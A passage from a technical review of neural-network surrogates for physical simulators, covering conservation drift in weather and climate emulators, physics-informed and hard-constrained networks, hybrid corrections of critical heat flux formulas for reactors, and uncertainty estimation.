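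Liu and colleagues then varied the number of past positions in the input. They examined each network by linear probing, which means trying to compute known physical quantities as weighted sums of the network's internal values. With only the last two positions as input, they could recover the force almost exactly (R² about 0.999). With 100 positions, they recovered the force less accurately (about 0.9) but the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly (0.998). They called the short-window network Newtonian and the long-window network Keplerian.

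This weakens any general claim that such networks cannot represent a law, but it does not show that they use one. A probe finds that a quantity can be read out of the network, and Vafa and colleagues point out that many quantities may be readable at once while the network relies on only some of them. Liu and colleagues also had to know which quantity to look for, and the orbits they used were simpler, with the same sun in every case.

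Short windows do not necessarily suit reactor surrogates. Two successive positions of a planet around a known sun determine its whole future path, but ten control-room readings leave much of a plant's state undetermined, which is probably why longer windows improved the rollouts of Jeong and colleagues. Even for planets, the networks with long windows made smaller errors than those that encoded the force.

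### Conservation of mass and energy

The best measurements of conservation errors come from weather forecasting, because the total amount of dry air in the atmosphere hardly changes over a forecast and the forecasts contain enough variables to calculate it. Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, took ten-day forecasts from every day of 2020, computed the global totals of dry air, water vapour and energy at each step, and fitted a straight line to each total. Water and energy can change for natural reasons, so they subtracted the trends in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics model. A forecast whose water and energy trends matched ERA5's would show zero drift in both.

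| Drift over ten days, % per day | Dry air | Water vapour | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics model) | +0.0003 | −0.101 | −0.010 |
| Pangu-Weather (network) | +0.0023 | −0.270 | −0.018 |
| GraphCast (network) | −0.0031 | +0.185 | −0.002 |
| NeuralGCM (physics solver with networks inside) | −0.0001 | +0.018 | +0.003 |

Pangu-Weather dried the atmosphere by about 2.7% in ten days relative to ERA5, and GraphCast moistened it by about 1.8%. Their dry-air drifts were tiny, but about ten times that of HRES, the physics model. GraphCast's energy drift, however, was smaller than that of HRES. Some of the figures also depend on the surface pressure, which Kasteleyn and colleagues needed to calculate every total. Where a model did not supply it, they estimated it from sea-level pressure or took it from ERA5. They used ERA5 pressure for NeuralGCM, which partly explains its near-zero drift in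 dry air.

Other emulators drift much faster. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) describes STRATA, a network that has no conservation law in its design or training and imitates a very detailed physics model called SCREAM. In one 24-hour rollout STRATA gained 0.51% in dry air and 0.76% in energy, while SCREAM's dry air did not change and its energy changed by 0.01%. A 0.51% gain in dry air raises the global average surface pressure by about 5 hectopascals, which is the sort of change a passing weather system makes locally.

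Developers can force the totals to balance by correcting the network's output after every step, which the next section covers. Comparing a network with and without the correction shows how much the network depends on it. *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators* (2026) makes this comparison for ACE2, a climate emulator from the Allen Institute for AI, using seven forecasts that started in October 1940. With the correction, the largest drift in dry air averaged 0.0625 pascals. Without it in either further training or forecasting, the drift was 1,332 pascals, more than 1% of normal surface pressure. The uncorrected network also predicted negative rainfall 33.1% of the time. Yet the corrected network's rainfall errors over ten days were 2.46% higher, so a network can obey a conservation law better while predicting slightly less accurately.

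A balanced total is therefore weak evidence about the network itself. Chapman, Schreck and Sha (2026), in *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*, describe a striking case. Their emulator predicts rainfall, evaporation and the water held in the air, and a corrector then multiplies all the rainfall by one factor $r$ so that the global water budget closes:

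$$r = \frac{\text{rainfall that the budget requires}}{\text{rainfall that the network predicts}}$$

If the network predicted half as much rain everywhere, $r$ would double and the corrected rainfall would be unchanged. The training program compared only the corrected rainfall with the target, so it could not detect such an error. Over 18 passes through the data, the required correction grew from 2.4% to 24.1%, and the network's uncorrected global rainfall went from 4.0% too low to 19.8% too low. The corrected budget closed to the last digit throughout, and the corrected global total improved slightly.

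Conservation is harder to check in the reactor surrogates. The surrogate of Jeong and colleagues returns ten readings, which can't be summed to give the plant's total mass of water or total energy, so an error in the balance would show only as a drift in one of the readings.

### Pushing the system

The strongest evidence that a purely data-driven network can respond correctly to a new disturbance also comes from weather. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, disturbed Pangu-Weather in four ways that do not resemble its training data. They started from the average atmosphere of a season, $\bar{x}$, which never occurs on any actual day. The network $N$ would normally change this state at each step, so they subtracted that change every time:

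$$x(t+1) = N(x(t)) - \left[N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}\right] + f$$

With no disturbance and no push $f$, the atmosphere does not change, so any change is a response to what the researchers added. They expected a local disturbance to cause changes all over the globe at once, since nothing in the training prevents it.

In one test of a neural-network weather model, researchers lowered the pressure surface a few kilometres up over a patch of the North Pacific and left the winds unchanged. Real air would start to flow towards the low, and the Earth's rotation would turn it until it blew around the low. After one hour the network's wind blew inwards at about 5 metres per second. After three hours it had reached 10 metres per second and begun to turn clockwise, and after six it ran nearly parallel to the pressure contours. The wind turned more slowly on the equator, where the rotation has little effect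 on it. In another test, low-pressure areas in the tropical Atlantic weaker than about 5 hectopascals did not intensify, while deeper ones grew into hurricanes. A storm that grew rapidly with water vapour present decayed when the researchers removed all of it.

Hakim and Masanam concluded that the model encodes realistic physics. However, they chose the four tests themselves and judged the results against textbook behaviour without running a physics model on the same cases, so the agreement is mostly qualitative. That agreement also may not extend to other networks. Kasteleyn and colleagues measured how much further forecast winds departed from balance with pressure than the winds in ERA5 did. After ten days the excess was 1.8 metres per second for Pangu-Weather and 28.8 for FuXi.

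Climate emulators show how a network can confuse the effects of two variables that move together in its training data. Over the past 80 years, carbon dioxide and sea surface temperature have risen together, and in simulations of a climate that has settled at a higher carbon dioxide level the sea is warmer too. Two earlier versions of the ACE2 emulator were trained on such data, produced by a physics model called SHiELD. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) tested them by changing one variable at a time. With the sea warmed by 4 °C and carbon dioxide left at historical levels, the version trained on recent history predicted that the land would cool, while SHiELD predicted that it would warm. With carbon dioxide held at its 1979 level and the sea warming as observed, the same version produced only about 0.3 °C of warming near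 the surface between 1980 and 2020, because it attributed too much of the trend to carbon dioxide. This emulator had reproduced the historical climate accurately, including years left out of its training.

The version trained on settled climates failed when the researchers suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide. In SHiELD the upper atmosphere took about 60 days to cool, and the lower atmosphere warmed gradually with the ocean. The emulator jumped almost at once to the settled climate for the higher carbon dioxide level, and its upper atmosphere cooled in under 15 days. Its developers had already acknowledged in *ACE2-SOM* (2024) that climates out of balance were a weak point. The emulator's rainfall also fell by almost 1 millimetre a day, roughly ten times as much as in physics models. Most of this drop came from the water-budget correction, which cut the rain to keep the budget closed when water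 vapour surged.

Clark and colleagues solved the problem with new data. They ran SHiELD nine times for five years each, warming the sea steadily by 1 °C a year while carbon dioxide jumped every 30 days to a random level between a quarter and four times a central value. An emulator trained partly on these runs predicted the response to the 4 °C warming with a typical error of 0.22 °C, and responded to the quadrupling of carbon dioxide at the right pace. It needed fewer training samples than either of its predecessors. Without the new runs, forcing energy to balance slowed the false response but did not remove it. With them, the emulator roughly conserved energy even without a correction to enforce it.

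Pangu-Weather probably did well because ordinary weather contains thousands of lows, dry spells and shifting winds that vary fairly independently, whereas carbon dioxide and sea temperature moved together in almost every sample. The remedy also needs a simulator, since nobody can vary the real planet's carbon dioxide at random. Reactor surrogates that learn from a system code have the same advantage, because an engineer can run the code with the pump on and the valve shut. The Korean groups did something similar by letting equipment fail at random times. A network trained on plant records would learn only from the combinations that procedures and operators' habits produced.

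### Heated length

The critical heat flux benchmark contains a milder example. Le Corre and colleagues warned that the heated length of the tube correlates with the limit but does not cause it, but all but two of the 31 institutions used it in their models because it improved the predictions.

A balance of energy suggests one reason why. In an evenly heated tube of diameter $D$ and length $L$, with mass flux $G$, all the heat that enters through the wall ends up in the water, so

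$$q = \frac{G\,D\,(h_{out} - h_{in})}{4L}$$

where $q$ is the heat flux and $h$ is the energy in each kilogram of coolant at the outlet and the inlet. For an 8-millimetre tube with a mass flux of 2,000 and an energy gain of 800 kilojoules per kilogram, $q$ is 1,600 kilowatts per square metre if the tube is 2 metres long and 800 if it is 4 metres long. The models do not receive the inlet energy, but the laboratories used a limited range of inlet temperatures, so the length narrows down the heat flux. A network can exploit this without representing anything about boiling. The relation belongs to the test rig and changes in a reactor, where coolant mixes between channels and the heating varies along the rod.

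Furlong and colleagues give a related explanation. The coolant's history upstream affects when cooling fails, and the length partly stands in for it. But two experiments can share the same diameter, length, pressure, mass flux and outlet quality and still differ in their inlet conditions, and so in their critical heat flux. A model with these five inputs can learn only how length and critical heat flux were correlated in the database.

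In the rod-bundle tests, such a model did not consistently do badly when the heating was uneven, though one would expect it to. The plain network with heated length as an input had a median error of 17.6% in evenly heated bundles and 18.4% in unevenly heated ones. Without heated length, the errors were 19.8% and 18.4%. A correlate can remain a useful predictor in a new setting if the relation partly holds there. But using the network to estimate how much a shorter heated section would raise the limit would be dangerous, because the designer would be treating a correlation in the database as a causal effect.

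### What defenders can reply

One reply is that system codes are full of fitted formulas too. Furlong and colleagues describe one example, the coefficient that sets how strongly coolant mixes between neighbouring channels in a fuel bundle. The EPRI report that accompanies the bundle experiments recommends 0.02 for every bundle because that value gave the smallest errors in predicted critical heat flux. A calibration for one five-by-five bundle gave 0.0044. A coefficient tuned this way can compensate for faults elsewhere in the code, in which case it does not measure mixing.

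This reply weakens the claim about laws, since a system code contains some genuine laws and many fits, but it has less force against the claim about conservation. A poor closure relation in TRACE makes steam form too quickly, but the code still subtracts every kilogram of that steam from the water. The same holds if a network supplies the closure. In *Accelerating Kinetic Fokker-Planck Simulations via a GPU-Native Deep Neural Network Surrogate* (2026), a network provides coefficients for a particle simulation of thin gases, which conserves mass to machine precision because the update never creates or destroys particles. Physics codes do have small conservation errors. SHiELD has an unexplained heating of 1.13 watts per square metre, but it is nearly the same in every climate, so Clark and colleagues could enter it as a constant. Under interventions, a fitted formula can fail outside its data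 just as a network can, but a code still represents the pump and the valve separately, so shutting the valve stops the flow however crude the friction formula is.

Another reply is that a network may encode physical structure that nobody built into it. The probes of Liu and colleagues support this for the claim about laws, and the Pangu-Weather tests support it for the claim about interventions. The emulator that came to conserve energy without a constraint supports it for conservation. But in all three cases, researchers discovered the structure by testing for it. Vafa's network had an R² above 0.9999 but no usable law of force, so an engineer cannot assume from accuracy alone that the structure is there.

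The most practical reply is that accurate prediction may be all a task requires, even if the network has not learned the physical laws. This seems right for many uses. An uncertainty study that draws its cases from the same distribution as the training runs needs accurate predictions, and the Keplerian networks predicted better than the Newtonian ones. Small failures of conservation can also be acceptable over short periods. GraphCast's extra 0.185% of water vapour a day is a minor error in a ten-day forecast. If that drift stayed constant for a year, the atmosphere would gain two-thirds more water, which would make a climate run unusable.

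The reply is much weaker for interventions, because they change the task. In the Othello experiments, the networks that had kept more of the board's structure did better on three new tasks that depended on the board. An operator who asks whether to start injecting water now or in an hour is asking about an intervention. The surrogate of Jeong and colleagues can answer many such questions because its training runs included random timings. But if an analyst enters a start time earlier than the pressure would have allowed, the network may predict the effect of water that could not have entered the reactor.

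## Building physical laws into the surrogate

A network may fail to learn a physical law from examples, but engineers often know the law and can impose it on the network more or less strictly. The least strict method is to penalise violations during training.

### A penalty in the training loss

A physics-informed neural network is trained on the usual data error plus a measure of how far its output departs from a known equation. Thulu and Wu (2026), in *Data-Driven and Physics-Informed Surrogate Modeling for Heat Conduction in the Pressurizer Wall*, built one for the pressuriser, the steel vessel that holds a pressurised water reactor's coolant at high pressure. In an accident the inside of its 15-centimetre wall can cool much faster than the metal behind it, and the temperature differences strain the steel. Heat moves through the wall according to

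$$\rho c_p \frac{\partial T}{\partial t} = \frac{1}{r}\frac{\partial}{\partial r}\left(k\,r\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial r}\right)$$

where $T$ is the temperature at radius $r$ and time $t$, $\rho$ the density of the steel, $c_p$ the heat that warms a kilogram by one degree, and $k$ the conductivity. The left side is the heat that a thin layer stores each second, and the right side is the net heat that reaches it from the neighbouring layers. For a network's prediction $\hat T$, the residual $\mathcal{R}$ is the left side minus the right side. It is zero wherever the prediction obeys the equation.

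The training program then minimises a weighted sum:

$$L = w_{data}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat T(r_i,t_i)-T_i\right)^2 + w_{phys}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{R}(r_j,t_j)^2 + w_{bc}L_{bc} + w_{ic}L_{ic}$$

The first term compares predictions with $N$ known temperatures. The second measures how far the prediction is from satisfying the equation at $M$ chosen points. The program can calculate the derivatives of $\hat T$ from the network itself, so this term needs no known temperatures and the engineer can place the points where there are no data. The last two terms measure errors at the faces of the wall and at the starting time. The weights $w$ set how much each kind of error counts in training. Thulu and Wu used 5,000 points for the second term and set all the physics weights to 1. Framatome's fast core model was trained with a similar loss.

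RELAP5-3D simulated three accidents: a loss of all power, a loss of coolant, and both together. A conventional heat calculation then supplied the temperatures inside the wall. Thulu and Wu fitted three models to these data:

| Model | R² | Typical error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-order polynomial | 0.978 | 7.5 K | 193.6 K |
| Plain network | 0.9996 | 1.0 K | 24.8 K |
| Physics-informed network | 0.987 | 5.7 K | 89.7 K |

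The paper reports some of these figures inconsistently. For instance, it also gives the plain network's largest error as 44.4 K, but the plain network performs better with either value.

Thulu and Wu nevertheless consider the physics-informed network more trustworthy for safety analysis. The plain network sometimes oscillated during sharp changes and overshot the temperature in the middle of the wall during the loss of coolant, while the physics-informed network's profiles stayed smooth. Smoothness matters because the stress depends on temperature differences across the wall. But a smooth profile can still be wrong by 90 degrees, and Thulu and Wu support their view mainly with plotted curves, not a measured error in those differences. The test points also seem to come from the same three accidents as the training points, so the comparison provides little evidence of how either network would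 perform in a different accident.

The practical gain is also small. The plain network takes the temperatures of the two faces as inputs, so RELAP5-3D has to run first. The remaining problem is one-dimensional heat flow, which an ordinary computer can solve in seconds.

### Small residuals and large errors

A penalty discourages violations but allows them, and a small penalty can go with a large error. Lee (2026), in *When and why can integral constraints improve the accuracy of physics-informed neural networks?*, gives a case simple enough to work by hand:

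$$-u'' + \varepsilon u = f, \qquad u'(0)=u'(1)=0$$

This equation could describe the steady temperature $u$ of a rod with insulated ends. A heater supplies heat $f$ along the rod, and the rod loses heat to its surroundings at a rate $\varepsilon u$. Suppose a network predicts $u+c$, the correct curve shifted by a constant. The shift changes neither the curvature nor the slopes at the ends, so it affects only the heat-loss term. The residual is $\varepsilon c$ and the penalty is $\varepsilon^2c^2$. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $c = 10$ degrees, the penalty is only 0.01, although every predicted temperature is 10 degrees too high.

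Lee proves that the squared error can be as large as $1/\varepsilon^2$ times the penalty. Here that is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, the square of the 10-degree error, so this example reaches the bound.

The remedy is to add a balance for the whole rod. In a steady state the total heat lost equals the total heat supplied, which fixes the average temperature:

$$\int_0^1 u\,dx = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_0^1 f\,dx$$

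If the loss also includes the squared error in this average, the same shift adds $c^2 = 100$, however small $\varepsilon$ is. When $\varepsilon$ is close to 1, the original penalty already penalizes the shift and the extra term helps little. Lee trained networks on four other equations and found the same pattern. The added balance reduced errors where the theory predicted a weak penalty and made little difference elsewhere. In one of the four, the ordinary penalty barely penalized a steep front in the wrong place.

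The accuracy of the added balance depends on the numbers in it. If the engineer's value for the heat-loss coefficient $\varepsilon$ is 10% too low, the target for the average temperature is 11% too high, and training will push the network towards that target.

Residuals can also mislead an engineer who uses them to choose between networks. Musah (2026), in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, trained pairs of networks that differed in one respect. In one test problem, the networks had to return a quantity, such as temperature, and its gradient. One network in each pair calculated the gradient from the quantity it returned, so the two always matched. The other returned the two independently and was trained with a penalty, weighted at 0.001, for any mismatch.

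In 53 of 64 pairs (83%) across two equations, the penalised network had the smaller equation residual but broke the rule linking its outputs, while its partner obeyed the rule and had the larger residual. Freedom to break the rule made the equation easier to satisfy. The very small penalty weight made this outcome more likely, but a larger weight can increase the equation residual. On a separate flow problem, raising the weight from 0.001 to 1 reduced the violation from 3.3 to 0.007 but increased the equation residual from 0.006 to 0.11.

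Musah advises comparing residuals only among networks that have first passed separate checks on such rules. Even these checks can miss a fault. In one test, Musah added a term that pulled the predicted flow towards swirls at four chosen places, as a researcher might do to encourage an expected pattern. The result passed every check. But when Musah deleted the source that was supposed to drive the flow, 95% of the swirl strength remained, so the physics had contributed almost nothing to the swirls.

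### Trouble in training

Independent users have found these networks hard to train. *Experience report of physics-informed neural networks in fluid simulations* (2022) describes an attempt to solve the equations of fluid flow without simulator data, using Nvidia's software for such networks. On a pattern of decaying swirls with a known exact solution, the network needed about 32 hours of training on modern graphics processors to match the accuracy that a conventional solver reached in less than 20 seconds on a graphics processor from 2013.

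The second test was flow past a cylinder, in which eddies break away from alternate sides. After 64 hours of training on eight processors, the network still predicted a steady flow without eddies. Its drag coefficient was 0.95, against 1.38 from the conventional solver, and close to the 0.97 and 0.83 that older studies had obtained by assuming steady flow. The users could not explain why the network missed the eddies. One likely reason is that the steady flow also satisfies the equations, so a penalty on the residual does little to move the training away from it. In reality, the slightest disturbance destroys the steady flow. Adding or enlarging layers did not help, and the users had no systematic way to find out what would.

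These tests are old, and they concern a harder task than fitting a surrogate, which has simulator data to guide it. The users recommend such networks mainly for problems with some data. But balancing the terms is still difficult, and Thulu and Wu also report trouble with the choice of weights, the scaling and the network's architecture.

The method also needs an equation, and for some quantities nobody has one. Ahmed, Gatti and Zio (2025), in *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Vertical Tubes by Physics-informed Neural Networks*, used the W-3 formula as the physics. One version of their training penalised differences between the network's predictions and the formula's. The other penalised differences in how the two outputs change with each input. The typical error was 16.6% for the plain network, 17.0% for the first version and 16.4% for the second. The shares of predictions within 20% of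 the measurements were 88.2%, 88.2% and 87.1%, respectively.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the physics improved the predictions, but differences this small could easily come from chance in training. The team tried physics weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, and the best were 0.04 for the first version and 0.001, the smallest non-zero value, for the second, which also suggests that the physics added little. This is probably because W-3 is itself a fit to experiments. It applies to pressures between 6.9 and 15.9 megapascals, whereas the measurements run from 0.1 to 20, so over much of the data the penalty pulled the network towards a formula that did not apply.

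### Constraints built into the output

An engineer can also arrange the calculation so that the output cannot break the law, whatever the weights are. In the earlier example of two closed tanks holding 60 and 40 tonnes, the network's predictions of 60.4 and 40.3 add up to 0.7 tonnes too much. The smallest change that restores the total takes 0.35 tonnes from each tank, which gives 60.05 and 39.95. This step is called a projection. For a list of predictions $\hat y$ that must satisfy the balances $Ay=b$, it is

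$$y = \hat y - A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1}(A\hat y - b)$$

For the tanks, $A$ is the row $(1\;\;1)$ and $b$ is 100, so the formula subtracts half the surplus from each prediction. Applying it at every step of a rollout removes the drift.

If the balance is true, a projection can never increase the total squared error. The corrected prediction is the nearest point to $\hat y$ that satisfies the balance. The true state also satisfies it, so by Pythagoras's theorem the corrected point is at least as close to the truth as $\hat y$. If the tanks still hold exactly 60 and 40 tonnes, the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.005. A single value can still get worse. If the network had predicted 60.7 and 40.0, the correction would give 60.35 and 39.65, making the second tank's value wrong although the network had it right.

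In another design, the network predicts the flow $F$ from the first tank to the second, and the program sets the masses to $60-F$ and $40+F$, which total 100 for any $F$. *Learning Under Laws* (2025) applies the balance to every cell of a grid. The overall total then balances too, because whatever leaves one cell enters its neighbour, as in a system code. *Guaranteeing Conservation of Integrals with Projection in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) also describes networks whose output is a flow field that by construction neither creates nor destroys fluid.

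Enforcing the mass balance does not make the prediction accurate. Suppose the tanks hold 60 and 40 tonnes and no water moves. If the network predicts $F=5$, the predicted masses are 55 and 45 tonnes, which satisfy the balance exactly but are each wrong by 5 tonnes. If it predicts $F=70$, the first tank's predicted mass is minus 10 tonnes, which also satisfies the balance, so the engineer has to add a separate limit to rule out negative masses.

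The constraint can also make predictions worse if it is false. Suppose a pipe breaks and 2 tonnes escape, leaving 59 and 39. A network trained on accidents with leaks might predict 59.1 and 39.1. A projection that assumes a closed system, with a total of 100 tonnes, would add 0.9 to each and return 60.0 and 40.0, which increases the errors tenfold and erases the leak. The engineer can add the leak to the balance, but the leak rate must then be predicted, and the balance will be satisfied even if that rate is wrong. Recording the size of each correction is therefore useful. Here the correction would be 1.8 tonnes, the only remaining sign of the break. A corrector similarly concealed a growing rainfall error in the climate emulator.

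The method also requires outputs that appear in a balance equation. If a surrogate returns only control-room readings, its developers would have to add masses and flows to its outputs before they could impose conservation of mass.

### Extrapolating the temperature of a heated rod

A hard constraint can fix values at the edges as well as totals. Yadav, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework*, used one in a test with a known exact answer. A rod one metre long starts at 20 °C. One end stays at 20 °C and the other jumps to 80 °C. With temperature rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the prediction at position $x$ and time $t$ is

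$$\hat\theta(x,t) = x + x(1-x)\,N(x,t)$$

where $N$ is the network's output. At $x=0$ and at $x=1$ the factor $x(1-x)$ is zero, so the ends are exactly right whatever the network returns. The training can then concentrate on the interior. In an ordinary physics-informed network the ends are slightly wrong, and the heat equation carries these errors inwards.

Yadav and colleagues trained the networks on data from 100 to 900 seconds after the jump and tested them on times outside that period. Later times are easier to predict because heat flow smooths out temperature differences, and errors fade with them. Predicting earlier times means reconstructing sharp detail that the smoothing has erased, so small errors grow. The table gives R² just before and just after the training period.

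| Model | 90 seconds | 910 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 0.818 | 0.988 |
| Recurrent network adapted to heat flow | 0.983 | 0.999 |
| Ordinary physics-informed network | 0.604 | 0.969 |
| Modified physics-informed network | 0.9997 | 0.99995 |

The ordinary physics-informed network did worse than the plain recurrent network in both directions, although its loss contained the exact equation. The modified version fixed the ends, used the logarithm of time as an input instead of time, and gradually extended training to earlier moments. The logarithm matters because the temperature changes extremely fast just after the jump, and a logarithmic scale spreads this change out. The comparison makes all three changes at once, so it does not show how much the hard constraint contributed by itself.

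Yadav and colleagues improved the recurrent network without putting any equation in its loss. They gave it the square root of time, because the depth heat reaches in a solid grows in proportion to that root. They also put more weight on errors near the ends and damped each step of the forecast. At 75 seconds, further from the data, it was more accurate than the modified physics-informed network, with an R² of 0.980 against 0.959. It also trained in 45 minutes rather than two hours, despite having 23 times as many weights, because the physics-informed network has to calculate derivatives for its residual, which is slow.

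For the physics-informed network, predicting at 90 seconds is extrapolation in a slightly different sense. There was no training data at that time, but training included the rod's starting temperature and the equation at times before 100 seconds, so the physical information covered both sides of that moment. The method should work well in such cases, provided that the equation and the starting state are known.

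The scores warrant caution. According to the introduction, the extrapolation settings were adjusted until the predictions matched the exact solution outside the training period, which nobody could do for a real plant. But according to a later section, the exact solution was used only to measure errors. The series printed as the exact solution also doesn't give a rod at a uniform 20 °C at time zero, though this may be only a misprint. The problem is also about as favourable as possible, because a single known equation with one parameter governs everything, whereas no such equation exists for a melting core.

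### Correcting a known formula

Where engineers have a trusted formula but no exact law, they can keep the formula and train a network on its errors. The hybrid model's prediction is

$$\tilde y(x) = f_{base}(x) + r_\theta(x)$$

where $f_{base}$ is the formula and $r_\theta$ is a network trained on the difference between measurements and the formula. The errors of a good formula are smaller and often simpler than the quantity itself, so the network has less to learn.

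Building in physical laws helps most when data are scarce. In *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) corrected two established formulas for dryout, Biasi and Bowring. Dryout is the form of critical heat flux in which the film of water on the wall disappears. They kept only measurements in the range where both formulas are valid and averaged the predictions of 20 networks.

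| Mean error | 7,350 training points | 9 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.95% | 35.4% |
| Biasi formula with correction | 1.85% | 6.1% |
| Bowring formula with correction | 1.88% | 6.4% |

With thousands of points, the plain network did almost as well as the hybrids, and its largest error (36%) was slightly smaller than theirs (38% and 41%). With nine points it was useless, but nearly all the hybrids' accuracy with so few points came from their formulas, which engineers had fitted to thousands of earlier experiments. The formulas alone had mean errors of 6.9% and 6.8%, and adding a network reduced these by less than one percentage point.

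A correction can also make a formula less accurate. With another type of network, whose weights are probability distributions, the Biasi hybrid trained on nine points had a mean error of 9.6%, higher than the formula alone. Furlong and colleagues state that it is impossible to guarantee this won't happen.

The network's correction is a fitted function, so it can be wrong where there are no data. In an invented example, a formula gives 2,000 kilowatts per square metre where experiments give 2,400, and the network learns to add 400. In a region without data, the formula gives 800 and the true value is 900. If the network still adds 400, the hybrid of formula and network predicts 1,200. That is 33% too high, whereas the formula alone would have been 11% too low, which is safe.

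Results from the CTF code show how much depends on the formula. *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* compares five methods on the held-back tube measurements and on 224 dryout experiments from the British laboratory at Harwell, published in 1967 and not used in training.

| Method | Mean error, held-back tubes | Largest error, held-back tubes | Mean error, Harwell tests |
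|---|---|---|---|
| Biasi formula | 20.6% | 4,630% | 9.5% |
| Bowring formula | 9.0% | 109% | 9.4% |
| Plain network | 3.3% | 67.5% | 7.8% |
| Biasi with correction | 5.5% | 4,446% | 3.6% |
| Bowring with correction | 2.9% | 607% | 6.1% |

The mean errors for the held-back tubes exclude each method's twelve largest errors. The plain network was nearly as accurate on average as the best hybrid, and its worst error was by far the smallest. The Biasi formula greatly overpredicts some low values outside its valid range, and the correction did not remove these errors. In the worst case, the Biasi hybrid predicted about 45 times the measured limit. An engineer who uses such a hybrid therefore has to enforce the valid range of the formula as well as that of the network. On the Harwell experiments, however, the Biasi hybrid was the most accurate of the five methods. (For the corrected Bowring formula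 on those experiments, the text gives 7.9% but the table gives 6.1%.)

### From tubes to bundles

Corrections learned on tubes may not carry over to the rod bundles in a reactor. In the study of 4,863 bundle experiments, Furlong and colleagues also tested the Bowring formula with a learned correction. On tubes, the correction reduced the median error from 32.5% to 7.7%, about the same as the plain network's 7.6%. On bundles, it reduced the error only from 36.9% to 28.7%, while the plain network's error was 20.2%. The correcting network had learned the formula's errors in tubes, which differ from its errors in bundles. Whether the corrected lookup table was more accurate than the plain network depended on whether the models used the heated length, so keeping a formula does not reliably help or harm.

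In a smaller study, *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles*, Furlong, Salko and colleagues (2026) simulated eight experiments on one bundle of 25 rods. The corrected lookup table had a mean error of 1.3%, compared with 14.8% for the plain network and 21% to 25% for the three uncorrected methods. Positive and negative errors cancel in that mean, and the typical size of the corrected table's errors was 6.4%. That was still the best result, but the corrected table overpredicted the limit in six of the eight experiments, by as much as 13.5%, while the other five methods underpredicted it in all eight. For a safety analyst, a method that is 15% too low every time may be easier to use than one that is about 6% off on average but usually too high, which is the dangerous direction. The analyst could subtract a margin from the corrected table's predictions, but eight experiments on one bundle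 are too few to determine how large it should be.

### One relation inside a code

The neural networks in CTF predict only the critical heat flux, and the code's own equations still conserve mass and energy. This method keeps more of the simulator's physics than any other in this section.

A wrong critical heat flux can still cause a large temperature error, even when energy is conserved, because CTF uses the value to determine how the surface is being cooled. In the earlier example of a rod giving off 2,100 kilowatts per square metre, a predicted limit of 2,600 instead of the true 2,000 makes the code continue to model ordinary boiling. With an illustrative heat-transfer coefficient of 100 kilowatts per square metre per degree, the calculated surface is 21 degrees hotter than the coolant. In reality steam covers the surface, the coefficient might be 3, and the surface would have to be 700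 degrees hotter than the coolant to give off the same heat.

This design also saves little time. A thousand evaluations of the network take less than 8 milliseconds, but the formula it replaces was also quick, and the code still has to solve all its other equations. To save more time, developers have to replace more of the calculation, as ASSAS considered doing with whole modules of ASTEC. The guarantee then covers less, because a network that replaces a module has to balance the mass and energy it exchanges with the rest of the code, and only a further constraint can ensure that it does.

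A model that keeps the solver still fails when the solver does not converge. In the large bundle study, 72 of 4,935 CTF runs did not converge, and the same 72 failed with all nine methods for critical heat flux. About 85% of the failures occurred at mass fluxes below 500 kilograms per square metre per second, where about a quarter of the runs failed, against roughly 1% elsewhere. Flow through a core drops to low levels when its pumps stop. A network that replaced the whole calculation would return an answer in those cases, but its developers would have few simulator runs there to train or check it with.

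## Detecting predictions that should not be trusted

When CTF fails to converge, the engineer knows that the case has no answer yet. A neural network returns a number for every input, and a bad number looks the same as a good one. Engineers can look for bad predictions by estimating the uncertainty of each one or measuring how far a case lies from the training data, then run the simulator on the doubtful cases. Both checks miss some errors, and each simulator run reduces the time saved by the surrogate.

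### Noise and ignorance

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge or data and shrinks as useful training data accumulate. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness or noise, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. *Uncertainty Quantification of Machine Learning to Establish AI Trustworthiness* (Wu, 2023) lists five sources of uncertainty in a trained model. Noise in the data is aleatory, and the other four are epistemic: gaps in the data, extrapolation, an unsuitable network design and the randomness of training.

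Most of the uncertainty in the critical heat flux data is noise. Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*, used 22,872 of the benchmark's public measurements, leaving out the least reliable. They estimated the noise at 8.6% of the predicted value and the model's own uncertainty at 2.2%, which gives a total of 8.9% (the root sum of squares). More tube tests of the same quality could therefore reduce the total by only about 0.3 percentage points, whereas more precise tests could reduce it a lot.

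A system code has no measurement noise, because the same inputs always give the same outputs. The outputs a surrogate is trained to predict can still look noisy if its inputs leave out part of the plant's state. In the earlier example, the same ten control-room readings corresponded to a peak temperature of either 900 K or 1,700 K, and only an additional input that distinguished the two cases could narrow that spread.

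### Four ways to estimate uncertainty

A network can estimate noise if it returns two numbers for each case, a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The training program then minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{\ln \sigma^2(x_i)}{2} + \frac{(y_i-\mu(x_i))^2}{2\sigma^2(x_i)}\right]$$

The second term penalises errors that are large compared with $\sigma$, and the first penalises a large $\sigma$, so the network cannot lower its loss by predicting a huge variance everywhere. For a single case with an error of 10 degrees, the loss is smallest when $\sigma$ is 10 degrees.

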